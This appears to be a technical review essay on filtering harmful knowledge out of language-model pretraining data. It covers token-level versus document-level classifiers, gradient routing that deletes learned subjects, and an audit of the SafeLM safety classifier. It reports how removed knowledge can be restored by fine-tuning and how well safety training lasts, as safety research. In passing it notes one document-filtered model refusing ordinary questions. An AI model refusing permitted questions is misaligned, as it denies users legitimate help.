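More recent documents contain even less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a standard EU form, lists the training text as more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest range on the form. OpenAI writes that it filtered the text for quality and safety. Its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. The form requires only a general description of these measures, so a developer can complete it without giving error rates. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes part of an improvement in alignment to the composition of the pretraining data but doesn't explain what changed.

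Anthropic hasn't said whether it used the filter from its research on the training data for its recent models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 briefly describes the training data and lists "deduplication and classification" among the filtering methods, but that description doesn't mention weapons. Anthropic also concludes in the card that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. So if Anthropic did filter out this knowledge, either enough of it remained or the model could work it out.

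Anthropic has a commercial reason to avoid such a filter. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards for vetted life scientists. Switching off a safeguard that checks conversations wouldn't give those scientists access to knowledge that the filter had kept the model from learning.

Reflection's much longer and more technical report on Beam, an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, gives no costs or error rates for its safety filters either. The filters removed sexual content and removed or redacted personal data. Reflection plans to detect individual harms in future models, so Beam apparently had no dedicated weapons filter.

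Yet Reflection did measure the errors of two filters for scanned documents. One looks for pages on which the text-recognition model got stuck repeating itself, and the other for blank or badly faded pages:

| Filter | Precision | Recall | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 89.5% | 92.0% | 0.06% |
| Blank pages | 98.2% | 96.5% | 0.06% |

By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that repetition affects about one page in 180. A random sample would contain too few cases to measure recall, so Reflection sampled more of the pages that looked likely to have the problem. It then weighted each page by one divided by its chance of selection. For example, if it checked one in ten of the suspicious pages and one in 10,000 of the others, a failure in the first group would count as ten pages and a failure in the second as 10,000. The weighted totals estimate the error rates for the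 whole corpus.

A developer could test a weapons filter in the same way. In the first section's example, the classifier missed 50 harmful documents among the nearly one million it didn't flag. Suppose a rough second score, such as the density of named entities, places 40 of those 50 in the most suspicious 1%. A sample of a thousand documents from that 1% would contain about four of them. The estimate would still be shaky, because a single miss found among the other 99% would change it a lot. But it would be based on real documents, and the developer could make it before training the model.

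## Scoring each token instead of each document

The harm filters described so far either keep a document or delete all of it. Neither option suits a text like the review article on vaccines, in which only two sentences might be dangerous. If a classifier scores every token, the developer can remove those sentences and keep the rest.

Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this by removing medical knowledge from small language models, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Medicine has standard exams, and a small model can learn enough of it for a filter to have a visible effect. Medicine also has closely related fields that a good filter should keep. They counted symptoms, treatments, physiology, virology and medical genetics as medical, but not public health, psychology or non-medical biochemistry.

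Medical text was scattered across the corpus. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, while 37% were more than a tenth medical. A document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. So even if the classifier judged every document correctly, half of the tokens it deleted would be non-medical. It would also keep some documents that were more than a tenth medical, and these would make up at least 19% of all documents (37% minus 18%).

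### Medical labels from a sparse autoencoder

Rathi and Radford needed text with a label on every token to train a token classifier. Labeling the tokens by hand would take a very long time, so they got the labels from the internals of an existing language model.

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because each one helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to convert this list into a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero for any given token, and then to rebuild the original from it:

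f = encoder(a), â = decoder(f)

training minimizes |a − â|² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in f)

Here a is the original list, f is the longer one, and λ sets how strongly training favors zeros. Each entry of f is a feature. Since only a few features can be active at once, many of them each respond to a single recognizable subject.

Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on one layer of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the description whether the feature was medical. They dropped features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600. Some covered health in general, and one covered research on a single drug.

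They labeled a token as medical if at least two of the 600 features were four or more standard deviations above their average. They required two because a single feature might have a misleading description. They then labeled a token next to a medical one if any of the features was active on it, however weakly, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. In "insert the catheter", for example, "catheter" might meet the first threshold by itself, and the label might then spread to "the" and from there to "insert".

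They chose these cutoffs mostly by looking at the results, and the labels still contain mistakes. The accuracy figures below for token classifiers measure agreement with these labels, so they don't show how often a doctor would agree with the classifiers.

### A small model that reads in both directions

Rathi and Radford then used the same distillation method as FineWeb-Edu. They labeled a sample of 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic texts, and trained a smaller classifier to predict the labels.

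The classifier has to see what comes after a token as well as before it. In a sentence that begins "The virus spread quickly through the office", only the rest of the sentence may show whether the virus infected people or computers. An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so its activations for "virus" can't reflect anything later. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. They joined the two sets of activations for each token and fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum converted into a probability:

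probability that the token is medical = σ(w · [h₁, h₂] + b)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two models, and σ converts the score to a probability, as in fastText. Only the weights w and the constant b are learned from the medical labels. The two language models stay fixed, which leaves the probe less room to memorize mistakes in the labels. The probe was trained on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.

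They fitted the same kind of probe to several other models. The validation set has the same mix of papers and web pages as the training data, and the test set contains only web pages.

| Model under the probe | F1, validation | F1, test |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large (395 million parameters) | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Small RoBERTa-style model (65 million) | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two-directional model (61 million) | 0.830 | 0.880 |
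| The same, with medical papers as half its training text | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger version (113 million) | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Largest version (224 million) | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Rathi and Radford explain that their 61-million-parameter two-directional model consists of two models of that size, 122 million parameters in all. If they count the others in the same way, the best classifier has 448 million parameters, slightly more than ModernBERT-large. Their claim that small specialized models beat large general ones therefore rests on the 122-million-parameter version, which beats ModernBERT by nearly seven points with less than a third of the parameters. ModernBERT might also have done better if they had fine-tuned all of it, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their document filter, instead of only fitting a probe.

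Rathi and Radford also built a document classifier on their largest two-directional model, and it reached an F1 score of 0.941 on the test set. This score isn't comparable with the token classifier's 0.894. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled each document as medical or not as a whole, while the token labels came from the autoencoder. The share of medical items also differs between the two tests, and F1 depends on that share. Most of all, deciding whether a page is about medicine is easier than deciding which of its words are. A fair comparison would be between models trained on the text that each classifier filtered.

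### What token scoring costs

A token classifier processes each token once, like a document classifier of the same size, so the usual rule for estimating compute applies. The table gives scoring compute as a share of training compute, assuming the scorer and the model process the same amount of text.

| Scorer | Beside Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter model | Beside a model with 49 billion active parameters |
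|---|---|---|
| Two 61-million-parameter models | 2.2% | 0.08% |
| Two 224-million-parameter models | 8.2% | 0.30% |
| Gemma 2 9B, for labels straight from the autoencoder | 165% | 6.1% |

If 224 million is the total for both directions, the figures in the middle row are half as large. The true figures may also be lower because the probe uses whichever layer works best, and the layers above it don't have to run.

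Building the best classifier could take more compute than running it. Rathi and Radford trained its two language models on about 80 tokens per parameter, which comes to roughly 4.8 × 10^19 FLOPs in total. That is about 12% of the compute needed to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common choice, and about 0.0005% of the compute used to train DeepSeek's larger model.

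A frontier developer could therefore score every token for well under 1% of the training budget. Even labeling the whole corpus with Gemma, which Rathi and Radford rightly call prohibitively expensive, would use about 6% of it.

Running a lightweight filter first would save little compute for a subject as widespread as medicine. If 77% of documents contain medical tokens, the filter can rule out at most 23% of documents. Text about weapons is much rarer, so a keyword filter could save most of the compute there, but it would miss any dangerous sentence without a keyword.

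Token labels also take more work to store and reuse. At one bit per token, labels for 30 trillion tokens fill almost 4 terabytes, which is easily affordable. But the labels only fit one way of splitting text into tokens, and Gemma splits text differently from Rathi and Radford's models. Rathi and Radford had to convert the labels, marking a new token as medical if it overlapped a medical one.

### Hiding the token or only its loss

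The developer can use the labels in two ways. Loss masking leaves the text intact but skips the flagged tokens when computing the loss that training tries to reduce:

loss = −Σ (1 − mᵢ) log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here mᵢ is 1 if token xᵢ is flagged and 0 otherwise. Flagged tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to produce them. It can still learn a little about medicine, for instance from the ordinary words that tend to follow the name of a disease.

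The stricter option, token removal, replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, which keeps it out of the model's input. The drawback is that this leaves gaps in many sentences.

Loss masking doesn't automatically make training faster, because the flagged tokens still pass through the model. *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training* (Chai et al., 2026) describes a system that skips some of the unnecessary computation, cutting training time by up to 34.7% when it filters half of all tokens. A harm filter would flag far fewer tokens and save correspondingly less time.

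### What the filtered models forgot

Rathi and Radford measured forgetting in compute. They took a filtered model's loss on medical text and worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold with token filtering and about 30-fold with document filtering. Training compute usually grows with the square of a model's size, because developers train larger models on proportionally more text. On that assumption, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million.

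The slowdown grew with model size. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but filtered models improved more slowly with size than unfiltered ones did.

On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which borders on medicine, and had no effect on other subjects. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded answers to everyday health questions, the token-filtered models gave correct answers ten to twenty times less often than the unfiltered one. For example, one described a cold as a lack of heat when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, and another said that botulism was caused by bullying, peer pressure and social media.

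The difference between masking and removing tokens was clearest when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers to restore their medical knowledge. They compared these models with one treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a subject. To match the unfiltered model, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much medical text as the RMU model, the loss-masked model needed three times as much, and the model trained with tokens removed needed 13 times as much.

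A model can still be trained to refuse questions about a subject filtered from its pretraining data, and token filtering made this easier. After training to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, the token-filtered model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that a token-filtered model learns to distinguish the words it was trained on from those it wasn't.

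Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so scoring only the later, higher-quality data would save effort but lose most of the benefit.

### How label errors weaken the filter

Rathi and Radford deliberately damaged the labels to see how much accuracy matters. They started from their best classifier, which agreed with the autoencoder labels on 89% of tokens, and flipped each of its decisions with probability r. A flip turns most correct decisions into errors but also corrects some mistakes, so the new error rate is

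1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r = 0.11 + 0.78r

Flipping 10% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%, and flipping half of them makes the labels no better than chance. For each noise level, Rathi and Radford trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters.

Slightly raising a low error rate made the filter much less effective, while raising a high one made little further difference. This makes sense if the filter's effectiveness depends on how much medical text the model trains on. Missing 2% of that text instead of 1% doubles the amount that gets through, while missing 41% instead of 40% barely changes it.

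The experiment may underestimate the damage from a given error rate because its errors are random. A random flip exposes a single medical word here and there, usually with the words around it still hidden. A real classifier tends to miss whole passages of a certain kind, such as text in slang or in another language, and those get through in readable form.

Rathi and Radford also found that more accurate classifiers generally made better filters. They filtered their corpus with each of the six classifiers in the table above, setting each threshold to flag exactly 20% of tokens, and trained models on the results. In Anthropic's experiments, the detector with the best test score had made the filter worse, but that score came from synthetic documents. Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on real web pages, which is probably why their test scores predicted filter quality better.

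A developer who can't get a more accurate classifier can lower its threshold and accept more false positives. In models with up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filters gave a better combination of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text, if the models were large enough. A large enough model can learn what it needs from the remaining text even if the filter removes nearly all of the medical text and much of the rest. O'Brien and colleagues also accepted more false positives by setting a very low threshold.

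More aggressive filters made the models worse at everything for a given amount of compute. The approach also depends on having plenty of harmless text left. Mohri and colleagues found that heavy filtering limits the performance of large models once text is scarce, so a developer who already trains on most of the available text would have to accept a larger loss in performance for the same recall.

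Labels can also be imprecise rather than wrong. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly less accurate at identifying medical tokens than those trained on token-level labels. The resulting filters were still effective, although the gap between the two widened as the trained models grew. Coarse labels are useful for subjects such as weapons, where an autoencoder might not have enough relevant features.

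The researchers trained a classifier on a 13-million-parameter model, used it to label new text, and trained their largest classifier on those labels. The large token classifier became more accurate than the small one that labeled its training data, but the large document classifier did consistently worse than its small counterpart.

A developer with poor labels has a better chance of improving on them by classifying tokens instead of documents. The reason may be the number of labels. A collection of 128,000 documents has at most 128,000 document labels but many millions of token labels, so a token classifier trains on many correct examples alongside each kind of mistake.

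Rathi and Radford warn that the benefits of scale could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that the filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. They tested models only up to 1.8 billion parameters, so they can't rule this out for frontier models.

The labels also came from models far more capable than the ones trained using those labels. Gemma and Claude are much better at medicine than a 1.8-billion-parameter model can be. A developer training the most capable model has no better model to label its data. An older model could probably still identify a paper on virology, but it might fail to flag an ordinary-looking passage that contains the missing step of a dangerous procedure.

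A passage can also improve a model's dangerous abilities without mentioning the subject. A classifier trained to recognize medical knowledge would keep such a passage, and that decision would count as correct in every test described here.

### Training on the flagged text and then deleting what it taught

If some target text will always get past the classifier, a developer can try to control which parts of the model it affects. Training computes a gradient for each parameter, which determines how that parameter changes. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing which parts of the network each piece of data can change. If text about a dangerous subject changes only one part, the developer can delete that part after training.

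Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the target subject and sort the training data into three groups:

| Data | Parts used to predict the text | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target | Whole model | Reserved part only |
| Confidently labeled as harmless | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
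| Unlabeled or uncertain | Whole model | Whole model |

After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero. Any target text that the classifier missed is in the last group, which can change the whole model, but in practice it mostly changes the reserved part. This happens because labeled examples have already made that part good at the subject, so the model uses it for similar unlabeled text too. The researchers call this absorption.

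To measure it, Shilov and colleagues trained models with up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removed the Spanish. They left a random share of the Spanish text unlabeled, like the false negatives of a classifier, and defined leakage as

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabeled Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the largest model was trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and larger models leaked less. An ordinary filter always leaks 100% by this definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

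These figures probably look better than they should. Deleting part of a network can make the model give Spanish words very low probabilities even if it still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this with an adjustment after training for most of their results, but not when measuring leakage. Spanish is also about as easy to tell apart from English as any target could be.

They also varied the false positive rate over its full range. Whenever the classifier missed some Spanish, masking removed more of the language than filtering did, and the advantage was largest when the classifier caught 40% to 80% of it. But masking doesn't preserve what the model learns from wrongly flagged text, because that learning goes into the reserved part of the model and is removed with it. The masked models were also somewhat worse at English than the filtered ones across most of the range.

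A test with natural errors used English Wikipedia and a 254-million-parameter model. The target was biology, and the labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, with one topic per article. An article on medicine could therefore contain a lot of biology without being flagged. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Shilov and colleagues report how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well:

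| Method | Biology | Neighboring sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |

Masking removed the most biology while keeping more of the neighboring sciences than the strict filter did. The filtered models did better on general knowledge than the unfiltered one because the freed-up compute went to training them on more general-knowledge text.

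The 5% loss on general knowledge (6% in one passage of the paper) is large compared with the compute needed for scoring. By the cost rule, 5% of the training compute for a model with 49 billion active parameters would be enough for a classifier with about 7 billion parameters to read the whole corpus. Masking is therefore worthwhile only if a much larger classifier would still miss too much.

When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models to restore their knowledge of biology, the masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million.

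*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small removable module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. A single training run yields 16 possible models, because each subject's modules can be turned on or off, while filtering would need a separate run for each model. In the tests on these subjects, text labeled with a subject always updated that subject's modules and updated the general part of the model half the time.

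Most of the GRAM experiments assume perfect labels, but one removed the labels from a random half of the training data. The filter had to treat unlabeled text as harmless and train on it. GRAM trained on it with every module switched on, relying on absorption. Roland and colleagues then removed all four subjects from 400-million-parameter models and measured how far through its training run an ordinary model reached the same loss:

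| Method, with half the labels missing | Removed subjects | General text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 85% | 99% |
| GRAM | 60% | 96% |

Lower is better in the middle column and higher is better in the last one. GRAM clearly removed more, though it slightly reduced general ability. But a model that has lost 40% of its training progress on a subject still has much of its skill, and that loss is very far from Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000.

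Part of the difference comes from the setup. Each of the four subjects had only about 20 million tokens of its own, compared with 8 billion tokens of general text, so even the ordinary model learned little that was specific to them. The general text also included FineWeb-Edu, which surely contains pages about viruses and computer security. Roland and colleagues assigned labels by dataset, so those pages counted as general text for every method. In separate tests with complete labels, the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

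GRAM may not be practical for a frontier developer. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and may never use it. It adds that some dangerous abilities might be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

The evidence on label errors is also incomplete. Shilov and colleagues' experiment with stories and the GRAM experiment both hid labels at random, so the unlabeled text closely resembled the labeled text, which is the easiest case for absorption. A real classifier misses text that looks different from its training examples. Text that it misses for lack of technical vocabulary might also fail to activate the module that learned from research papers. The Wikipedia test had some errors of this kind, but nobody measured how many. Roland and colleagues list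 non-random label errors as a question for future research.

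## One safety classifier, built in 2025 and audited in 2026

In most of the cases so far, only the people who built a classifier measured its accuracy. The SafeLM classifier, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built and released in 2025, is an exception. In 2026 a group led from the Swiss university EPFL ran it over more than a trillion tokens, then checked a sample of what it had flagged.

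### A scale from safe to highly unsafe

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used FineWeb-Edu's method but scored pages for safety instead of educational value. GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, rated sample web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the team trained even smaller models to predict the ratings.

The scale measures how suitable a page is for a general audience, and its lower half has little to do with danger. Mild swearing or a mention of alcohol gets a 1. A brief mention of politics or religion gets a 2, as does medical advice without a disclaimer. Stereotypes, non-graphic sex and passing references to weapons get a 3. Conspiracy theories and strong slurs get a 4. Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts and publishing someone's personal information without consent get a 5. A page gets the highest score that applies to anything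 in it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reuses this scale with a newer model, Qwen 3 8B, to score every document in a training set.

The examples for the embedding models included 30,000 pages from FineWeb, most of them harmless. The team added 9,000 toxic texts from the message board 4chan and two existing datasets. (That makes 39,000 examples, although the paper's summary gives 10,000.)

Safe pages still greatly outnumbered unsafe ones, so the team gave unsafe examples more weight during training. For the larger embedding models, a mistake on an unsafe page counted 100 times as much as a mistake on a safe one. This makes a classifier much quicker to flag text. Let p₀ be the probability that a page deserves a 0, and pₖ the probability that it deserves a higher score k. With this weighting, even a classifier that had learned these probabilities perfectly would give the page a 0 only if

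p₀ > 100 × pₖ for every k from 1 to 5

A page that is 97% likely to be safe and 2% likely to deserve a 5 would therefore get a 5. The team accepted such mistakes because it wanted to catch as much unsafe text as possible.

Maini and colleagues also had several general language models score pages with the instructions they had given GPT-4o-mini. The Llama models failed to answer in the required format about a quarter of the time. When the team forced the format, these models often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that GPT-4o-mini and human readers had rated 0. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4, for self-harm and radiation exposure, to a cheerful article about a student who built motorized sunglasses. The article opened with a joke about the sun being a massive glowing ball that sends out radiation. A small Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten a 3 for illegal activity.

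The team settled on Qwen 2.5 7B. They scored each document with both Qwen and gte-base, a fine-tuned embedding model, and took the higher score as final. The classifier they released is gte-large, a larger embedding model, which the EPFL group later used.

### What the developers measured

Maini and colleagues tested the scorers on pages that they had kept out of training, treating GPT-4o-mini's ratings as correct:

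| Scorer | Parameters | F1 score, averaged over the six ratings | Recall, pages rated 1 or more | Recall, pages rated 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | None | Not given | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | Not given | 10.4% | 26.5% |
| gte-base | 137 million | 0.41 | 77.5% | 68.2% |
| gte-large (released) | 434 million | 0.45 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.33 | 90.1% | 78.1% |
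| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 billion | 0.35 | 89.4% | 52.3% |
| Higher of gte-base and Qwen | 7.1 billion | 0.36 | 95.4% | 74.8% |

The first two rows are the baselines. Both did very badly, though the comparison puts Llama Guard at a disadvantage. A mention of beer is enough for a page to score 1 on this scale, and Meta built Llama Guard to check conversations with chatbots, not to flag pages like that.

The recall figures all correspond to whole numbers of pages out of 453 or 151, so the test set apparently had 453 pages that GPT-4o-mini had rated 1 or more, including 151 rated 3 or more. With only 151 pages, chance could easily move a figure in the last column up or down by seven points.

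Together, gte-base and Qwen caught 113 of the 151 more serious pages, only ten more than gte-base caught alone. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 128, so they must often have missed the same pages.

The most important omission is precision. A program that flagged every page would have perfect recall, and Llama 3.1 8B's high recall is probably due partly to over-scoring. The F1 scores do reflect false positives, but they are averages over six ratings, so a developer can't use them to work out how much of the flagged text is harmless. Adding Qwen lowered the F1 score from gte-base's 0.41 to 0.36, which suggests that the extra recall came with many extra mistakes. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that the combined scorer over-predicts on pages rated 0.

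### A scorer four times the size of the model

The team used the scores to prepare data for models with 1.7 billion parameters. The Hugging Face model card for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B* says the model was trained on 600 billion tokens, which took about 6.1 × 10^21 FLOPs by the 6ND rule. Processing the same number of tokens with Qwen would take 8.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, 37% more than training the model.

It isn't clear how much of the corpus Qwen scored. Maini and colleagues write that they filtered 600 billion tokens and ran Qwen on their pretraining data, which taken literally means all of it. But they don't give a separate figure for Qwen, and the 600 billion tokens of training may include repeats, which need scoring only once. If Qwen scored only a deduplicated copy of FineWeb-Edu, which Su and colleagues estimate has about 200 billion tokens, scoring took about 46% as much compute as training.

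These figures leave out the scoring instructions, which run to several hundred words and precede every page. For short pages, the instructions could add a lot of compute unless the software processes them once and reuses the result. Qwen also generates its answer one token at a time, which takes more GPU time than the FLOP count suggests.

By comparison, gte-base would need 2.7% of the training compute to process all 600 billion tokens. Qwen therefore used about 50 times as much compute per token to catch those ten extra pages and a larger number of milder ones. The extra compute isn't worth it for a university group, though a frontier developer could easily supply it.

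### What the second group found

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues at EPFL trained models on web text into which they had inserted short first-person comments about values. They wanted to place many of these comments in harmful documents, which they found by running the gte-large classifier over about 1.15 trillion tokens of Dolma 3. They treated a score of 3 or more as harmful, which flagged 4.7% of the documents.

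They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model, score samples of the flagged documents again:

| Classifier's score | Share of documents | Documents that Opus scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | Not checked |
| 1 | 9.7% | Not checked |
| 2 | 8.2% | Not checked |
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 97% |

Of the 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5, Opus scored only 2.7% (about 26) a 5 and 61% a 0 or 1. Deleting only the documents with the top score, as a cautious developer might, would mostly remove harmless text with this classifier.

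These results show that between 10% and 38% of the flagged documents deserved a 3 or more. They don't give an exact precision for the threshold of 3, because a document that Opus lowered from 5 to 3 would still count as harmful. That range means the classifier wrongly flagged only about 3% to 4% of all documents, but harmful documents are so rare in this corpus that the false positives outnumber them.

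Typical false positives included WHOIS records, lists of piracy keywords, search-engine spam, chemical safety data sheets and source code. WHOIS records show who registered a web address, often with a name and phone number, and disclosing personal information scores a 5 on the scale. Safety data sheets describe how chemicals can burn or poison people. The classifier's training examples were mostly web pages and toxic posts, so they probably included little code, in which "kill" and "execute" are common commands.

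The heavy weighting of unsafe examples can explain why so many harmless pages scored 5 rather than an intermediate score. If the classifier assigns even a small probability to personal data or violence on a page, the weighting turns that into a top score. The 9,000 added toxic texts probably made this worse. They were almost a quarter of the training examples, so the classifier learned a much higher rate of severe text than the web contains.

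Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between the judges. The classifier learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini, which might have confirmed more of the 5s than Opus did. A WHOIS record with a private person's home address arguably deserves a 5 if the scale is read literally, though few developers would want to treat it like a death threat.

### The documents nobody checked

Minder and colleagues point out that their audit can't measure false negatives, because they drew both samples from documents with scores of 3 or more. Among 1,000 documents scored 3 or 4, Opus raised only three to a 5. So the classifier rarely underrates a document that it has flagged, but the audit didn't cover the 95% of documents that the classifier left unflagged.

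In the developers' own test, which is the best available clue, gte-large missed about a third of the pages rated 3 or more. If it did the same on Dolma 3, it missed one harmful document for every two it caught. Combined with the limits on precision, this would mean that between one in 400 and one in 100 of the unflagged documents are harmful.

That is common enough to measure. If the estimate is right, a random sample of 2,000 unflagged documents, about as many as the group checked in the audit, should contain between 5 and 20 misses. Checking such a sample would have given at least a rough figure for recall. Misses that should have scored 5 are surely much rarer, and measuring them would require a larger or better-targeted sample, such as the weighted one that Reflection used for scanned documents.

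### Why 579 GPU-hours is surprisingly little

Scoring the 1.15 trillion tokens took about 579 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GH200 processors, or 0.5 GPU-hours per billion tokens. At the earlier example rate of $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $1,450. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which has about a quarter as many parameters, took 0.4 GPU-hours per billion tokens.

Processing 1.15 trillion tokens with a 434-million-parameter model takes about 1.0 × 10^21 FLOPs by the 2ND rule. Finishing in 579 GPU-hours would require each GPU to perform 479 trillion operations a second, and more if the estimate included attention. Minder and colleagues reached 415 trillion when training their largest model on the same kind of GPU, with software built for the purpose. A small classifier is very unlikely to use a GPU more efficiently than that, so it must have processed fewer than 1.15 trillion tokens.

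One reason is deduplication. Dolma 3 repeats its better documents two to seven times, and the 1.15 trillion tokens include the repeats. The group's software scored each document once per file and copied the score to any duplicates in that file. It would have scored a document again if a copy appeared in another file, so the saving depends on how the copies were spread across files.

Truncation may also have reduced the amount of text scored. Maini and colleagues ran gte-large with a limit of 2,048 tokens. In their tests they scored every chunk of a longer document, but scoring only the first chunk is faster. If duplicates and truncation together halved the amount of text, each GPU performed about 240 trillion operations a second, a believable rate.

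Scoring a corpus without repeats, and reading every document to the end, should therefore take more than 0.5 GPU-hours per billion tokens. At 200 trillion operations a second, 1.15 trillion tokens would take about 1,400 GPU-hours, or 1.2 per billion.

The 579 GPU-hours of scoring were still only 9% of the about 6,300 it took to train one model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. If the classifier had read everything, its share of the FLOPs would have been 11% by the cost formula. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took a far larger share of the GPU-hours than of the FLOPs. The close match here shows that a developer can avoid much of that gap.

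### Filtering with the scores

Maini and colleagues trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on raw data and another only on documents that scored 0. They gave both models the same safety training, then fine-tuned them on grade-school math problems to see how well the safety training lasted. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with.

The filtered model's rate was 43.8%, worse than the 38.8% for the model trained on raw data. On general benchmarks, the filtered model averaged 42.7%, almost the same as the other model's 42.8%. The researchers' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it.

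This is plausible, but a five-point difference between what appear to be single training runs is weak evidence. The filter was also very broad. On Dolma 3, gte-large alone gives 23% of documents a score above 0, and the combined scorer that Maini and colleagues used is stricter. A filter like this removes news about elections, advice about medicines and a lot of harmless text that the scorer misjudged. We therefore can't infer much from this result about a narrow filter for weapons-related text.

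Putting the unsafe material back in a different form worked better. Adding rewritten versions of the documents scored 1 to 3 lowered the attack success rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, then educational texts about why such requests are wrong, lowered it to 20.0%. Some of that gain surely comes from practice at refusing, which is what the test measures, rather than from keeping the information in the corpus.

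In a follow-up by much of the same group, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when the rewritten texts and refusals first appeared. With ordinary sampling, and before any safety training, the model trained only on safe data throughout was the least safe. Models that switched to the mixed data 20% or 60% of the way through were the safest. The study supports the claim that rewriting works better than filtering alone. It doesn't repeat the more surprising comparison, in which filtering was worse than doing nothing, because its four main settings don't include a model trained on raw web text.

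*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also concludes that filtering and rewriting aren't enough, based on synthetic experiments in which models generalized from safe data to unsafe behavior.

The EPFL group trained one of its baseline models with a much milder filter. It skipped the loss on every document with a score of 3 or more, which excluded 5.5% of the tokens. The documents sat in separate training sequences, so this had practically the same effect as deleting them. The researchers then gave all their models the same further training and compared them.

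Filtering made little difference here. In the smaller of the two sizes tested (1.7 billion parameters), the filtered model chose the option that fitted the group's written principles 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the unfiltered one. Guessing would get 25%, and with 678 questions a gap of four points could be chance. On moral dilemmas about risky AI behavior, all five models of this size had misalignment scores within about four points of each other. Their general abilities were also similar.

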